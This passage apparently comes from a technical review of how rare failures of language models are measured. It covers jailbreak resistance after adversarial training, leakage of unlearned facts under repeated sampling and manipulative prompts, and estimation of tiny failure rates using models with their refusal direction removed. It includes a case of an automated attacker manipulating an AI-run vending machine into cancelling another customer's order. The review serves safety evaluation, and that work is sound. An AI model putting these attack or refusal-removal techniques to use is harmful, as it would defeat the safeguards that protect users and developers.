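Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is at most 15 times the average chance per attempt, or 3.15 percent at 0.21 percent per attempt. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have had a higher average success rate per attempt than the internal ones, at least 0.57 percent.

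GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell about 18-fold on OpenAI's internal test and threefold on Gray Swan's. The difference is not surprising, since the internal test used GPT-Red, the kind of attacker that OpenAI also used in training, while Gray Swan's attacks were a curated selection. The model may have improved most against familiar attackers, but the tests differ in too many ways to show that this is the cause.

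For jailbreaks, OpenAI also measures whether the model avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts that attackers are allowed. Each attempt is a conversation of several turns in which the attacker changes strategy in response to the model's replies. The measure is the complement of the any-of-*k* rate, but with adaptive conversations instead of repeated samples from one prompt.

OpenAI calls the result the worst-case defender success rate, but "worst-case" means the worst of *n* attempts by the attackers in the test. A better attacker could do more damage in the same number of attempts. Attackers may also learn from one attempt to the next, making later attempts more dangerous. GPT-Red did this with an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, one of which was to cancel another customer's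 order. Counting only the attempts on the real machine leaves out the practice that made them effective.

Testers can use a held-out attacker, one that supplied no training data, to check whether a model has learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on. Half the prompts in each of GPT-6 Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from such an attacker, and OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these tests.

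The multi-turn test is stronger evidence because its attackers could respond to GPT-6 Astra itself, whereas the fixed prompts were aimed at earlier models. These attackers were also held out from training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones used in training. GPT-6 Astra did better against them than earlier models had. But attackers developed within one company may all overlook the same techniques. A held-out attacker also becomes less useful each time developers adjust the training in response to its results, because this indirectly fits the model to it.

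### Fewer failures, or different ones

Better results against held-out attackers suggest that adversarial training shrinks the tail of failures, at least beyond the exact attacks used in training. Gray Swan's results also support this, and Redwood Research's contractors needed longer to find failures even without the tool. If training had only moved the failures, new searches should have been about as successful as before.

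The evidence that training creates new failures is weaker. Redwood Research looked for new failures and found mostly old ones, although it tested a small filter and relied on the failures that its contractors happened to find. More often, training seems to leave untested failures in place, and attackers move on to them. For example, Hu and colleagues found that adversarially trained models could still comply when someone put a request in the past tense. OpenAI likewise found new threats that could break existing models as it scaled up GPT-Red's training.

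A lower average failure rate benefits ordinary users even if some attacks still work, but a determined attacker will use the best technique that remains. Cutting the success rates of nine techniques to nearly zero gives little protection against such an attacker if the tenth still works half the time and is easy to find. If the tenth takes months to find, the nine fixes have made an attack much harder. Developers therefore need to know how long it takes to find a new working attack, as well as how often known attacks succeed.

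Developers also need to check that old fixes survive in new models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and began another round of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Jailbreak resistance can still decline from one model to another. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that after OpenAI observed such declines, it changed how readily those two models, released in November, refused high-risk requests.

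SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a related problem that the biosecurity group found before the release. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the requests in one of the group's tests, unlike earlier models. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed the weakness in the model.

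## Knowledge that remains after unlearning

A model can pass the usual unlearning tests on TOFU or WMDP and still reveal facts it should have lost. The tests give the whole forget set a single score, usually based on one answer to one wording of each question. Some facts appear only on a later attempt or under a different wording, and a few facts that remain barely affect an average over hundreds of facts.

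### One output per question

Most unlearning tests use one greedy output per question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when someone keeps asking. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* outputs to a question, averaged over the forget set. If each output gets a score *S* between 0 and 1 for how much of the answer it reveals, then for one question

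leak@k = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)]

On TOFU, an output scores 1 if it implies the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A small model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another assigns the score. With these binary scores, leak@k is the any-of-*k* rate on the forget set.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw *k* outputs and keep the highest score, but the result depends heavily on luck. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number *n* and average the highest score over every possible set of *k* outputs. If *c* of the *n* outputs leak, this average is

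1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, if 2 of 200 outputs leak, the estimate for *k* = 128 is 1 − (72 × 71)/(200 × 199), or 87 percent, whereas a single batch of 128 would give either 0 or 1. For graded scores, the estimator applies the same formula at every threshold between 0 and 1 and averages the results.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, then used several methods to unlearn 20 of its 200 authors. They sampled 200 outputs at temperature 1 for each of the 400 forget questions. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another recent method.

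| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 64 | *k* = 128 | Retain set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

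LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO up to 64 outputs and more at 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted a power law to each method's results, but the fitted curves don't show this reversal. They put LoUK at about 0.52 and BLUR-NPO at about 0.54 after 128 outputs. The reversal is unlikely to come from the random choice of outputs, because when the researchers repeated the whole evaluation of one model 25 times, its score at 128 outputs had a standard deviation of only 0.007. A different set of 400 questions might still change the order.

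Averaging over all the outputs would hide much of the leakage. NPO's greedy outputs leaked on 19 percent of the questions, and 20.5 percent of its sampled outputs leaked. With sampling, the questions that the model had passed in the greedy test leaked in 10.7 percent of outputs, while those it had failed leaked in only 62.4 percent. These two changes almost cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. About 42 percent of the leaking sampled outputs came from questions that the model had passed in the greedy test.

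Leakage also depends on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to reach a total probability of *p*. With *p* at 0.2, sampling more outputs hardly increased leakage on TOFU, even at temperature 1. This suggests that leaks often begin with an unlikely token. In one example from a set of news articles, the fact to forget was a price of £45.50. In two leaking outputs, the first digit had an average probability of about 18 percent, and the second about 64 percent. A company can set a low top-p on its own service, but anyone who has the weights can choose another value.

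### What a retrained model scores

The retrained model never learned the forgotten facts, yet its score rises from 0.169 to 0.622. Part of every other score in the table must therefore come from guessing or from errors by the scoring model. If the retrained model's correct answers were spread evenly, it would have answered practically every question correctly at least once in 128 outputs. It did so for only 62 percent, so its correct answers were concentrated on certain questions, probably the easiest to guess. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, point out that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right half the time by guessing.

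BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model at every *k*, so their rising curves alone are not evidence that they left knowledge behind. NPO and GradDiff score above it. On a rough scale where 0 is the retrained model's score and 100 is the score before unlearning, NPO rises from 31 with one output to 47 with 128, and GradDiff rises from 77 to 81. By this measure, repeated sampling makes NPO look worse, but by much less than the jump from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

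Leak@k averages over questions, so a method can score below the retrained model and still leave particular facts in place. One TOFU question concerns the field of a fictitious author whose books are about leadership. In a test at temperature 0.8, even the most revealing of the retrained model's 128 outputs gave the wrong answer, "psychology", while the BLUR-NPO model produced the correct one. Testers would need to compare the unlearned and retrained models question by question to find such cases.

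### Forgetting the answer or avoiding it

RULE (Robust Unlearning under LEak@k) is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. After a round of ordinary unlearning, the model produces 20 outputs for each forget question. Any output that reveals the answer joins the forget set, and the model trains on the enlarged set. After three rounds, leak@128 was 0.041, and the retain set score was the highest in the table. The whole procedure took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

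A model that had only lost the facts would still guess some answers correctly and score well above 0.041. RULE seems to have taught the model to avoid correct answers, which can itself reveal information. If a model answers a yes-or-no question a hundred times and never says yes, the answer is probably yes. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) discusses this kind of problem as the Streisand effect, in which unlearning makes an item more noticeable. Developers might accept a model that systematically avoids answers about dangerous knowledge, but for a person who wants their data erased, such a model is a poor substitute for one that never had the data.

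RULE also had an advantage in this test because it trained on the same 400 questions, with the same scoring model that graded it. A second experiment used MUSE-News, a benchmark built from news articles, and its training questions did not overlap with the test questions. RULE started from a model already unlearned with BLUR-NPO and lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68. The score measured word overlap with the correct answer, and on the retain set it fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The benchmark, model and scoring all differed from the TOFU experiment, so the new questions may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the near-zero result on TOFU is probably weak evidence of how RULE would do on questions it hadn't trained on.

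On WMDP, a low score had another cause. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biology questions. After unlearning with NPO, its accuracy stayed at about 26 percent, close to chance, however many outputs they drew. A model that guessed afresh each time would have picked the right letter at least once on nearly every question within 128 attempts, so the unlearned model was not guessing this way. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the unlearned model chose it 94 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the original.

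When the model had to write freely instead of choosing from options, it produced strings of placeholder symbols or incoherent text. The judge found no leaks, so both measures looked excellent. A model treated with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forgotten material, could still write answers, and its leakage rose with repeated sampling.

Multiple-choice tests of general ability can miss this kind of damage. Singh and colleagues note that these tests are scored on the option the model rates most likely, so the model never has to write. In their experiments, GradDiff lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only from 59.6 to 57.5 percent. But when a judge compared the unlearned model's replies to ordinary requests with the original model's, its win rate was only 22 percent, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. A developer who checked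 only forgetting and MMLU could choose a model that was barely usable.

### One wording per question

Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. They wrote 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas, and had language models write 15 paraphrases of each question. They tested each fact 30 times, asking every paraphrase once on its own and once after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourages a model to reply. A language model judged the answers.

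This worst-case scoring raised the measured accuracy of the original Llama-3.2-3B model by 31 percentage points compared with using a single wording, and that of unlearned models by up to 43 points. Trying more wordings also produces more lucky guesses, so the researchers asked for specific dates, names and places to limit guessing. Because the facts came from pretraining, there was no model retrained without them for comparison.

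| Method | Facts recovered in at least one version | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 50% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 10% |
| RMU | 12% | 37% |
| NPO | 6% | 27% |
| GradDiff | 2% | 22% |
| JensUn | 0% | 48% |

JensUn, the researchers' own method, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget questions while keeping its other outputs close to the original's. It uses a loss that changes the model only gently at first. The training included five paraphrases of each question, none of which appeared in the test. If a test finds none of 100 facts, the true rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the rule of three. On a harder benchmark about famous people, JensUn's model still answered at least one version of 6 percent of the questions when the researchers made it unlearn 10 people at once, and of 17 percent when they made it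 unlearn 20.

Deliberate attacks can produce a much wider gap. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, to unlearn two TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B. The resulting model's forget quality (the p-value in TOFU's test) was 0.999, almost a perfect score. A second language model then wrote and refined eight kinds of manipulative prompts for each of the 40 questions. On average, 74.7 percent of these attacks succeeded.

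The gap arises because forget quality depends on the probabilities that a model assigns to prepared answers after a plain question, whereas the attacks test what it writes when attacked. The small number of questions does not explain the gap. With 40 questions, a p-value of 0.999 is possible only if at most three facts are intact, even when the rest match the retrained model exactly.

The 74.7 percent is an attack success rate, not the share of facts that survived. Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a judge's leakage score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.2. When one of them checked ten outputs by hand, the judge was right on seven. Two of the errors were invented answers that the judge counted as leaks, and the third was a correct answer that it missed. The attack success rate was 87.5 percent before unlearning, but Gupta and colleagues report no rate for a retrained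 model. A retrained model might well score high too, based on the evidence from leak@k.

In the study's main example, the SimNPO model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never learned the fact could easily guess from the name. Guessing is less likely to explain other outputs. For example, a model unlearned with another method, AltPO, repeated almost word for word a sentence about the same author winning the Prix Goncourt. Some knowledge clearly survived, but the study can't show how much.

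When the 40 questions were plainly translated into seven languages, only 3 percent of outputs counted as leaks. That rate is based on word overlap, which can miss a correct answer in another language, so it is not comparable with the rate for the English attacks.

### Facts that come back

Further training can show whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped stating it. If the fact returns after training on unrelated material, the model must still have held it in some form. Singh and colleagues trained their unlearned models on data unrelated to the five historical topics, then repeated the worst-case test. Accuracy rose from 2 to 51 percent for GradDiff and from 1 to 40 percent for KL-Div, which resembles JensUn but uses a different loss. It rose only from 12 to 14 percent for RMU and from 0 to 3 percent for JensUn. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such test for RULE.

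In a harder version, the researchers retrained the models on the retain set, which covers the same historical topics but not the forgotten facts. JensUn's accuracy then rose to 23 percent with 200 steps of unlearning, but only to 3 percent with 400. The worst-case score before retraining did not show this improvement, since it was 0 percent after 200 steps and 1 percent after 400. A developer who stopped once the model failed every version of every question would have stopped at 200 steps and missed much of the benefit. The extra steps did not help GradDiff, whose accuracy after the same retraining was 53 percent in both cases.

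### Easy and hard items in one average

The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, produced some of the most detailed evidence on individual items. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to make a classifier that estimates age from photographs of faces forget some of the people in its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues, who ran the competition in 2023, later compared 1,024 unlearned models with 1,024 retrained ones, image by image. For each image in the forget set, they looked for the confidence threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separated the two groups of models. From the rates at which this rule mistook unlearned models for retrained ones (FPR) and the reverse (FNR), they calculated

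ε = max{ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR]}

where δ is a small constant. An ε of 0 means that nobody could tell the groups apart from that image. If the best rule is wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction, ε is about 2.2. The highest measured values were around 6, which corresponds to error rates of only 0.25 percent.

Some images came close to this maximum for all twelve methods tested, while others were easy for every method. The competition's score for forgetting gave little weight to the hard images. An image's points halved with every increase of 0.5 in ε, and the score was the average over all images. An image with an ε of 3 earned about 1/64 of the points of one near 0, so a method lost almost no points if that image went from 3 to 6. Triantafillou and colleagues had considered scoring by the largest ε instead, but rejected this because they thought it too pessimistic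 and because many methods were about equally bad on their worst images.

Average accuracy was a worse measure. Continuing to train on the retained photographs left the model with 93.6 percent accuracy on the forget set, compared with 85.6 percent for retrained models. Other methods had similar gaps from the retrained models' accuracy but very different scores when the researchers looked at each image.

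### What makes an item hard to unlearn

If developers could identify hard items in advance, they could give them more training or test them more thoroughly. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, predict difficulty from a model's circuits, the internal connections that matter most for a particular answer. They first run a trial unlearning to find examples that are clearly easy or clearly hard, and trace the circuits for both groups in the original model. Each new item then gets a score between 0 and 1 according to which group its circuit resembles more:

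difficulty = (1 − *s*ₑ) / [(1 − *s*ₑ) + (1 − *s*ₕ)]

Here *s*ₑ and *s*ₕ are its similarities to the easy and hard circuits. Hard items tended to depend on longer pathways that ran closer to the model's final layers.

Cheng and colleagues used these scores to build easier and harder forget sets from TOFU. They measured unlearning as 100 minus the percentage of word overlap with the forgotten answers. Across four methods, the average was 57.8 on the standard set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. The hard set lowered every method's result by 10 to 18 points. The same method with the same settings can thus look considerably better or worse depending on which facts it has to remove. The difficulty scores depend somewhat on the trial unlearning. When the researchers used a different loss for that step, the new scores correlated at 0.76 with the old ones.

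Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, unlearned one image at a time from small classifiers to look for signs that an image is hard to unlearn. They rated each image by how much the classifier's prediction for it changed and how well the classifier still handled other images. Neither an image's distance from the boundary between classes nor the number of similar images in the training data predicted its rating. Hard images tended to need more epochs (passes of training) before the classifier changed its prediction, but developers can observe this only after unlearning begins.

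Even that pattern depended on the method. On photographs of house numbers, the correlation between the number of epochs and how easy an image was ranged from −0.36 to −0.85 across three methods. It was +0.44 for SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forgotten image. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a few identifiable neurons may encode some images. A method that targets those neurons could remove such an image easily, while a broader method would have to disturb much of the network.

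Other studies also found that the hard items differ between methods. The two competition entries with the best forgetting scores had little overlap in their hardest images. Gupta and colleagues compared leakage scores for the same 320 combinations of question and attack type across four methods, and the correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. Some of this difference is probably noise, since their judge was unreliable and the attacking model adapted its prompts to each target. However, the competition's measurements are much more precise and also show differences between methods. Some items seem to be hard for nearly every method, while others are hard only for some. A developer who changes methods therefore needs to look for hard items again.

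### Stopping item by item

Developers could keep unlearning each item until that item passes, instead of ending the whole run when an average passes. Rizwan and colleagues got their epoch counts from a simple version of this, with a limit of 20 steps. They recorded when the classifier's prediction for a single image changed. With SalUn, the predictions for some difficult images had still not changed by the limit.

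However, a changed prediction is a poor sign of forgetting. In the competition, models trained without the forgotten photographs still classified 85.6 percent of them correctly. Training a model until it got every photograph wrong would make it behave less like those models on most of the photographs. A better rule would stop when the outputs for an item look like those of models trained without it. This requires training such models for comparison, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

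RULE partly addresses the hard cases in language models by concentrating extra training on questions that still leak. In each round, only these questions add new outputs to the forget set. But the number of rounds is fixed in advance, so training can end while some questions still leak.

Checking every question takes little time when the model is small. Reisizadeh and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to generate 200 outputs for each of the 400 TOFU questions and 30 minutes to score them. Ruling out rare leaks takes many more outputs. By the rule of three, a question with no leaks in 200 outputs could still leak up to 1.5 percent of the time. At that rate, it would have an 86 percent chance of leaking at least once in another 128 outputs.

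## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw outputs until enough of them fail. For rare failures this takes so many outputs that researchers have looked for shortcuts.

### The cost of direct sampling

If a prompt has failure probability *p* and testers draw *n* outputs, they can expect *np* failures. The relative standard error of their estimate, meaning its typical error as a share of the true value, is

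√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures testers see. Four failures give a relative error of about 50 percent, and 100 give about 10 percent. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 40,000 outputs to expect four failures and a million to expect 100. At a million outputs per request, testing all 313 StrongREJECT requests would mean generating and judging 313 million outputs.

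The number of outputs needed to estimate a failure rate rises in proportion to the failure's rarity. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that estimating a probability of one in a billion with a 10 percent error takes about 10¹¹ outputs.

### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Importance sampling needs fewer outputs because it draws them from a second model that fails more often. For each failing output, testers calculate a weight, which is the output's probability under the model they are testing divided by its probability under the second model. They then add up the weights and divide by the total number of outputs, including the safe ones. Let *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) be the probabilities that the tested and second models write reply *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is

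(1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

To see why this is unbiased, take the expected value of a single term when the second model writes the reply:

Σₓ *Q*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = *p*

*Q*(*x*) cancels, leaving the tested model's failure probability. This works only if the second model has some chance of writing every failing reply that the tested model can. Testers can calculate each model's probability of writing a reply by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the reply's tokens.

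Suppose a model can respond to a request for help forging a prescription only by refusing, listing the steps, or putting the steps in a story. The table shows the probability of each response for this model and for two possible second models.

| Reply | Tested model | Good second model | Weight | Poor second model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| Story | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.001% | 8 |
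| List | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.999% | 0.00004 |

With the good second model, 1,000 outputs contain about 400 stories and 100 lists, each with a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct failure probability. The relative error is about 3 percent. Direct sampling would need about 10 million outputs to reach the same relative error.

### Choosing the second model

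Angell and colleagues create their second model by modifying the one being tested. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction while the model writes. Removing more of it produces more failures but also makes the replies less like the original model's. To limit this difference, they can blend in the original model's token probabilities or switch back to it after the first few tokens.

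The ideal second model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the tested model. Sampling from it directly would require having already solved the problem, so Angell and colleagues try many settings on a tenth of the requests, estimate which comes closest to this ideal, and use that setting for every request.

The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. For example, 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no failures about 95 percent of the time. The method also worked on leading but harmless questions, where the failures were flattery or invented facts, and it helped most when those failures were rarest.

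The reference values for these comparisons came from 10,000 direct samples per request, so they are imprecise for rare failures. Ten failures in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the reference sample. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 20,000 would have had a 61 percent chance of being left out, and if it stayed in, its reference value would have been at least twice the true probability. The comparison provides good evidence down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but little evidence about the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces, some below one in a billion.

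### When the second model fails differently

The poor second model in the table fails half the time, but almost always by listing the steps, while the tested model's failures are mostly stories. In 99 of every 100 runs of 1,000 outputs, the second model writes no stories. Testers see about 500 lists and estimate a failure probability of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining run, a single story with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.8 percent, 80 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but a tester with one run will almost certainly get an underestimate that looks reliable.

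Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error in a formula for the squared relative error:

(1/*n*) [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

Here *r* is the second model's failure probability, and *D* (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much the second model's mixture of failures differs from the tested model's. *D* is zero for the good second model and about 32,000 for the poor one. The poor model's large *D* gives a relative error of 800 percent after 1,000 outputs, compared with about 320 percent for direct sampling, so a badly chosen second model can make the estimate less accurate.

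Testers can't reliably tell from the sample whether it has missed some ways of failing. One common check is whether a few large weights dominate the estimate, but in most runs with the poor model all the failures have the same weight, so the estimate passes. Yang and colleagues therefore treat equal weights as rough feedback, not as proof that the sample covers every way of failing.

Drawing half the outputs from the tested model itself would help a little, because no weight could then exceed 2, which would rule out the wild overestimates. But a run of 1,000 outputs would still miss the stories more than 95 percent of the time. High estimates are easier to trust because testers can confirm them with a modest number of direct samples, as Angell and colleagues did for their worst rewrites. Low estimates matter more to a developer deciding whether to stop training, but confirming them would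 take far more direct samples.

Yang and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by training the second model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the tested model to increase a signal related to the failure, with a penalty for changing the token probabilities too much. The penalty grows when the importance weights become uneven. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it needs no examples of the failure.

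They tested it mainly on whether a chosen token appeared anywhere in an output, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Researchers can find the true probability of such an event with little compute by adding up the model's probability for the chosen token at each step until the token first appears. Every output then contributes to the result, even if the token never appears in it.

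For tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training is counted. Its estimates were still rough. With 128 outputs per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

Harmful behaviour is harder to turn into a training signal than the presence of a token. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the signal, such as issuing a delete command. A signal that also rewards harmless deletions wastes some samples, but one that misses a way of deleting data is more dangerous, because the penalty cannot bring back failures that the signal does not cover.

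### Following a trend between two models

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe model, but draws outputs from a series of mixtures between the two. At each token, it combines their scores (logits):

*z* = *αz*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*z*ᵤ

where *z*ₜ comes from the tested model and *z*ᵤ from the less safe one. At *α* = 0 the mixture is the less safe model, and at *α* = 1 it is the tested one. Testers measure the failure rate at values of *α* where failures are common enough to count, plot its logarithm against *α*, and extend a straight line to *α* = 1. If the rate were 10 percent at *α* = 0.5 and 1 percent at 0.7, the line would reach about 0.03 percent at 1.

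The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B and a version of that model with its refusal direction removed. They used HarmBench requests on which the original model had not failed in 100 attempts, and measured how well the estimates separated requests that led to at least one failure in 100,000 attempts from those that led to none. The method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs and did better than importance sampling.

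This saving is for ranking requests, and estimates that were all 100 times too low would rank them equally well. It therefore isn't comparable with Angell and colleagues' saving of 10 to 20 times, which is for estimating accurately. The comparison also used a basic form of importance sampling, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to bring the two models closer together.

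Extrapolation has the same weakness when the less safe model fails differently. At *α* = 0.4, a mixture of the tested model and the poor second model from the table lists the steps 1.3 percent of the time and tells a story 0.003 percent of the time. If testers drew a few hundred outputs, the only failures they would see would be lists. In this simple example, the logarithm of the odds of a list against a refusal falls in an exactly straight line, ending at odds of 2 in 100,000. Importance sampling gives the same wrong answer in 99 runs out of 100, so agreement between the two methods would not be reassuring.

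One proposed remedy is to limit the factor by which the less safe model can raise any token's probability. With a limit of 2, no event in a 100-token reply could become more than 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the less safe model could no longer obscure other failures by raising the probability of one word without limit. The developers replied that this was mainly a way to choose the second model for importance sampling. It is unknown whether the straight-line trend would hold under the limit.

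### Rare inputs

The methods so far keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead set the temperature to 0, so that each input always gives the same output, and estimate how often a randomly drawn input makes the model produce a chosen next token.

The researchers tested small models with one, two or four layers on eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words drawn according to their frequency. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. They then gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model runs, or 65,536, which is too few for direct sampling to measure the target probabilities of one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

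Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling over inputs, which used the model's gradients to find input tokens that made the target token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, needed no failing input. It recorded the activations just before the model's final output, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token.

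Importance sampling gave the best results overall, but it works only if the search can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a particular hash, but easy to estimate how often a random input would do so. An estimate based on activations might therefore detect a risk that adversarial search could not.

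In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the importance sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which testers would not have in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own activation-based method was less biased, but its estimates varied more.

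The ranking of the last two methods depended on how heavily each kind of error counted. Wu and Hilton measure error as *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate, so a tenfold underestimate scores 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. Quadratic logit decomposition did better on this measure because it erred on the high side. Parulekar and Liu's method did better or roughly tied when both kinds of error counted about equally. The reference values were themselves uncertain for the smallest probabilities, because a probability of one in a billion produces only about four hits in 4.3 billion runs, for a relative error of 48 percent.

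### Reaching a failure in stages

If testers can score how close an output is to a failure, they can approach the failure gradually. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do this with a Markov chain, in which each output is a modified version of the one before. They cut a completion short, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result, favouring extreme scores. In the simplest version, they always accept a higher score and accept a score lower by *d* with probability *e*^(−*λd*), where *λ* sets the strength of the preference. With *λ* = 1, they would accept a drop of two points about 14 percent of the time. Running chains with several values of *λ* and reweighting the results gives probabilities for the original model.

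The test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and estimated how often it wrote text that was unusually hard to read. With the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Some of the least readable completions were just the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, yet the model gave them fairly high probabilities. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so those are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

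The method needs a score that changes gradually, because if a judge gives every refusal zero, the scores don't show which refusals are closer to a failure. Small changes may also never reach a very different kind of output. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none of them.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for extreme responses in stages. They started with random prompts, kept those with the most extreme responses, and made small changes to them to produce more prompts at least as extreme. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second and a tenth of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 percent. The researchers used this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude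 Sonnet 4.6 wrote excessively long responses, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. They built the prompts from another model's tokens, so the results allow comparisons on a common set of prompts but don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the tested model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Outputs | Judge |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | Weights | Judge, examples of harmful and harmless requests |
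| Iterative Unalignment | Weights | Failure test, trainable signal related to the failure |
| Logit path extrapolation | Token scores | Judge, less safe version of the model |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Weights | Specified input distribution |
| Markov chain sampling | Outputs | Gradual score |
| Staged search over prompts | Outputs | Gradual score, specified prompt distribution |

A company can meet most of these requirements for its own models, since it has the weights and usually some less safe versions. Outside testers can often see only a model's outputs. Markov chain sampling doesn't require the weights, but it does require a service that lets testers write the start of a reply and have the model continue it.

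With importance sampling, a single false alarm by the judge can greatly inflate the estimate. In the example with the good second model, a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 outputs, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0021. People can check for this by reading the few flagged outputs with the largest weights.

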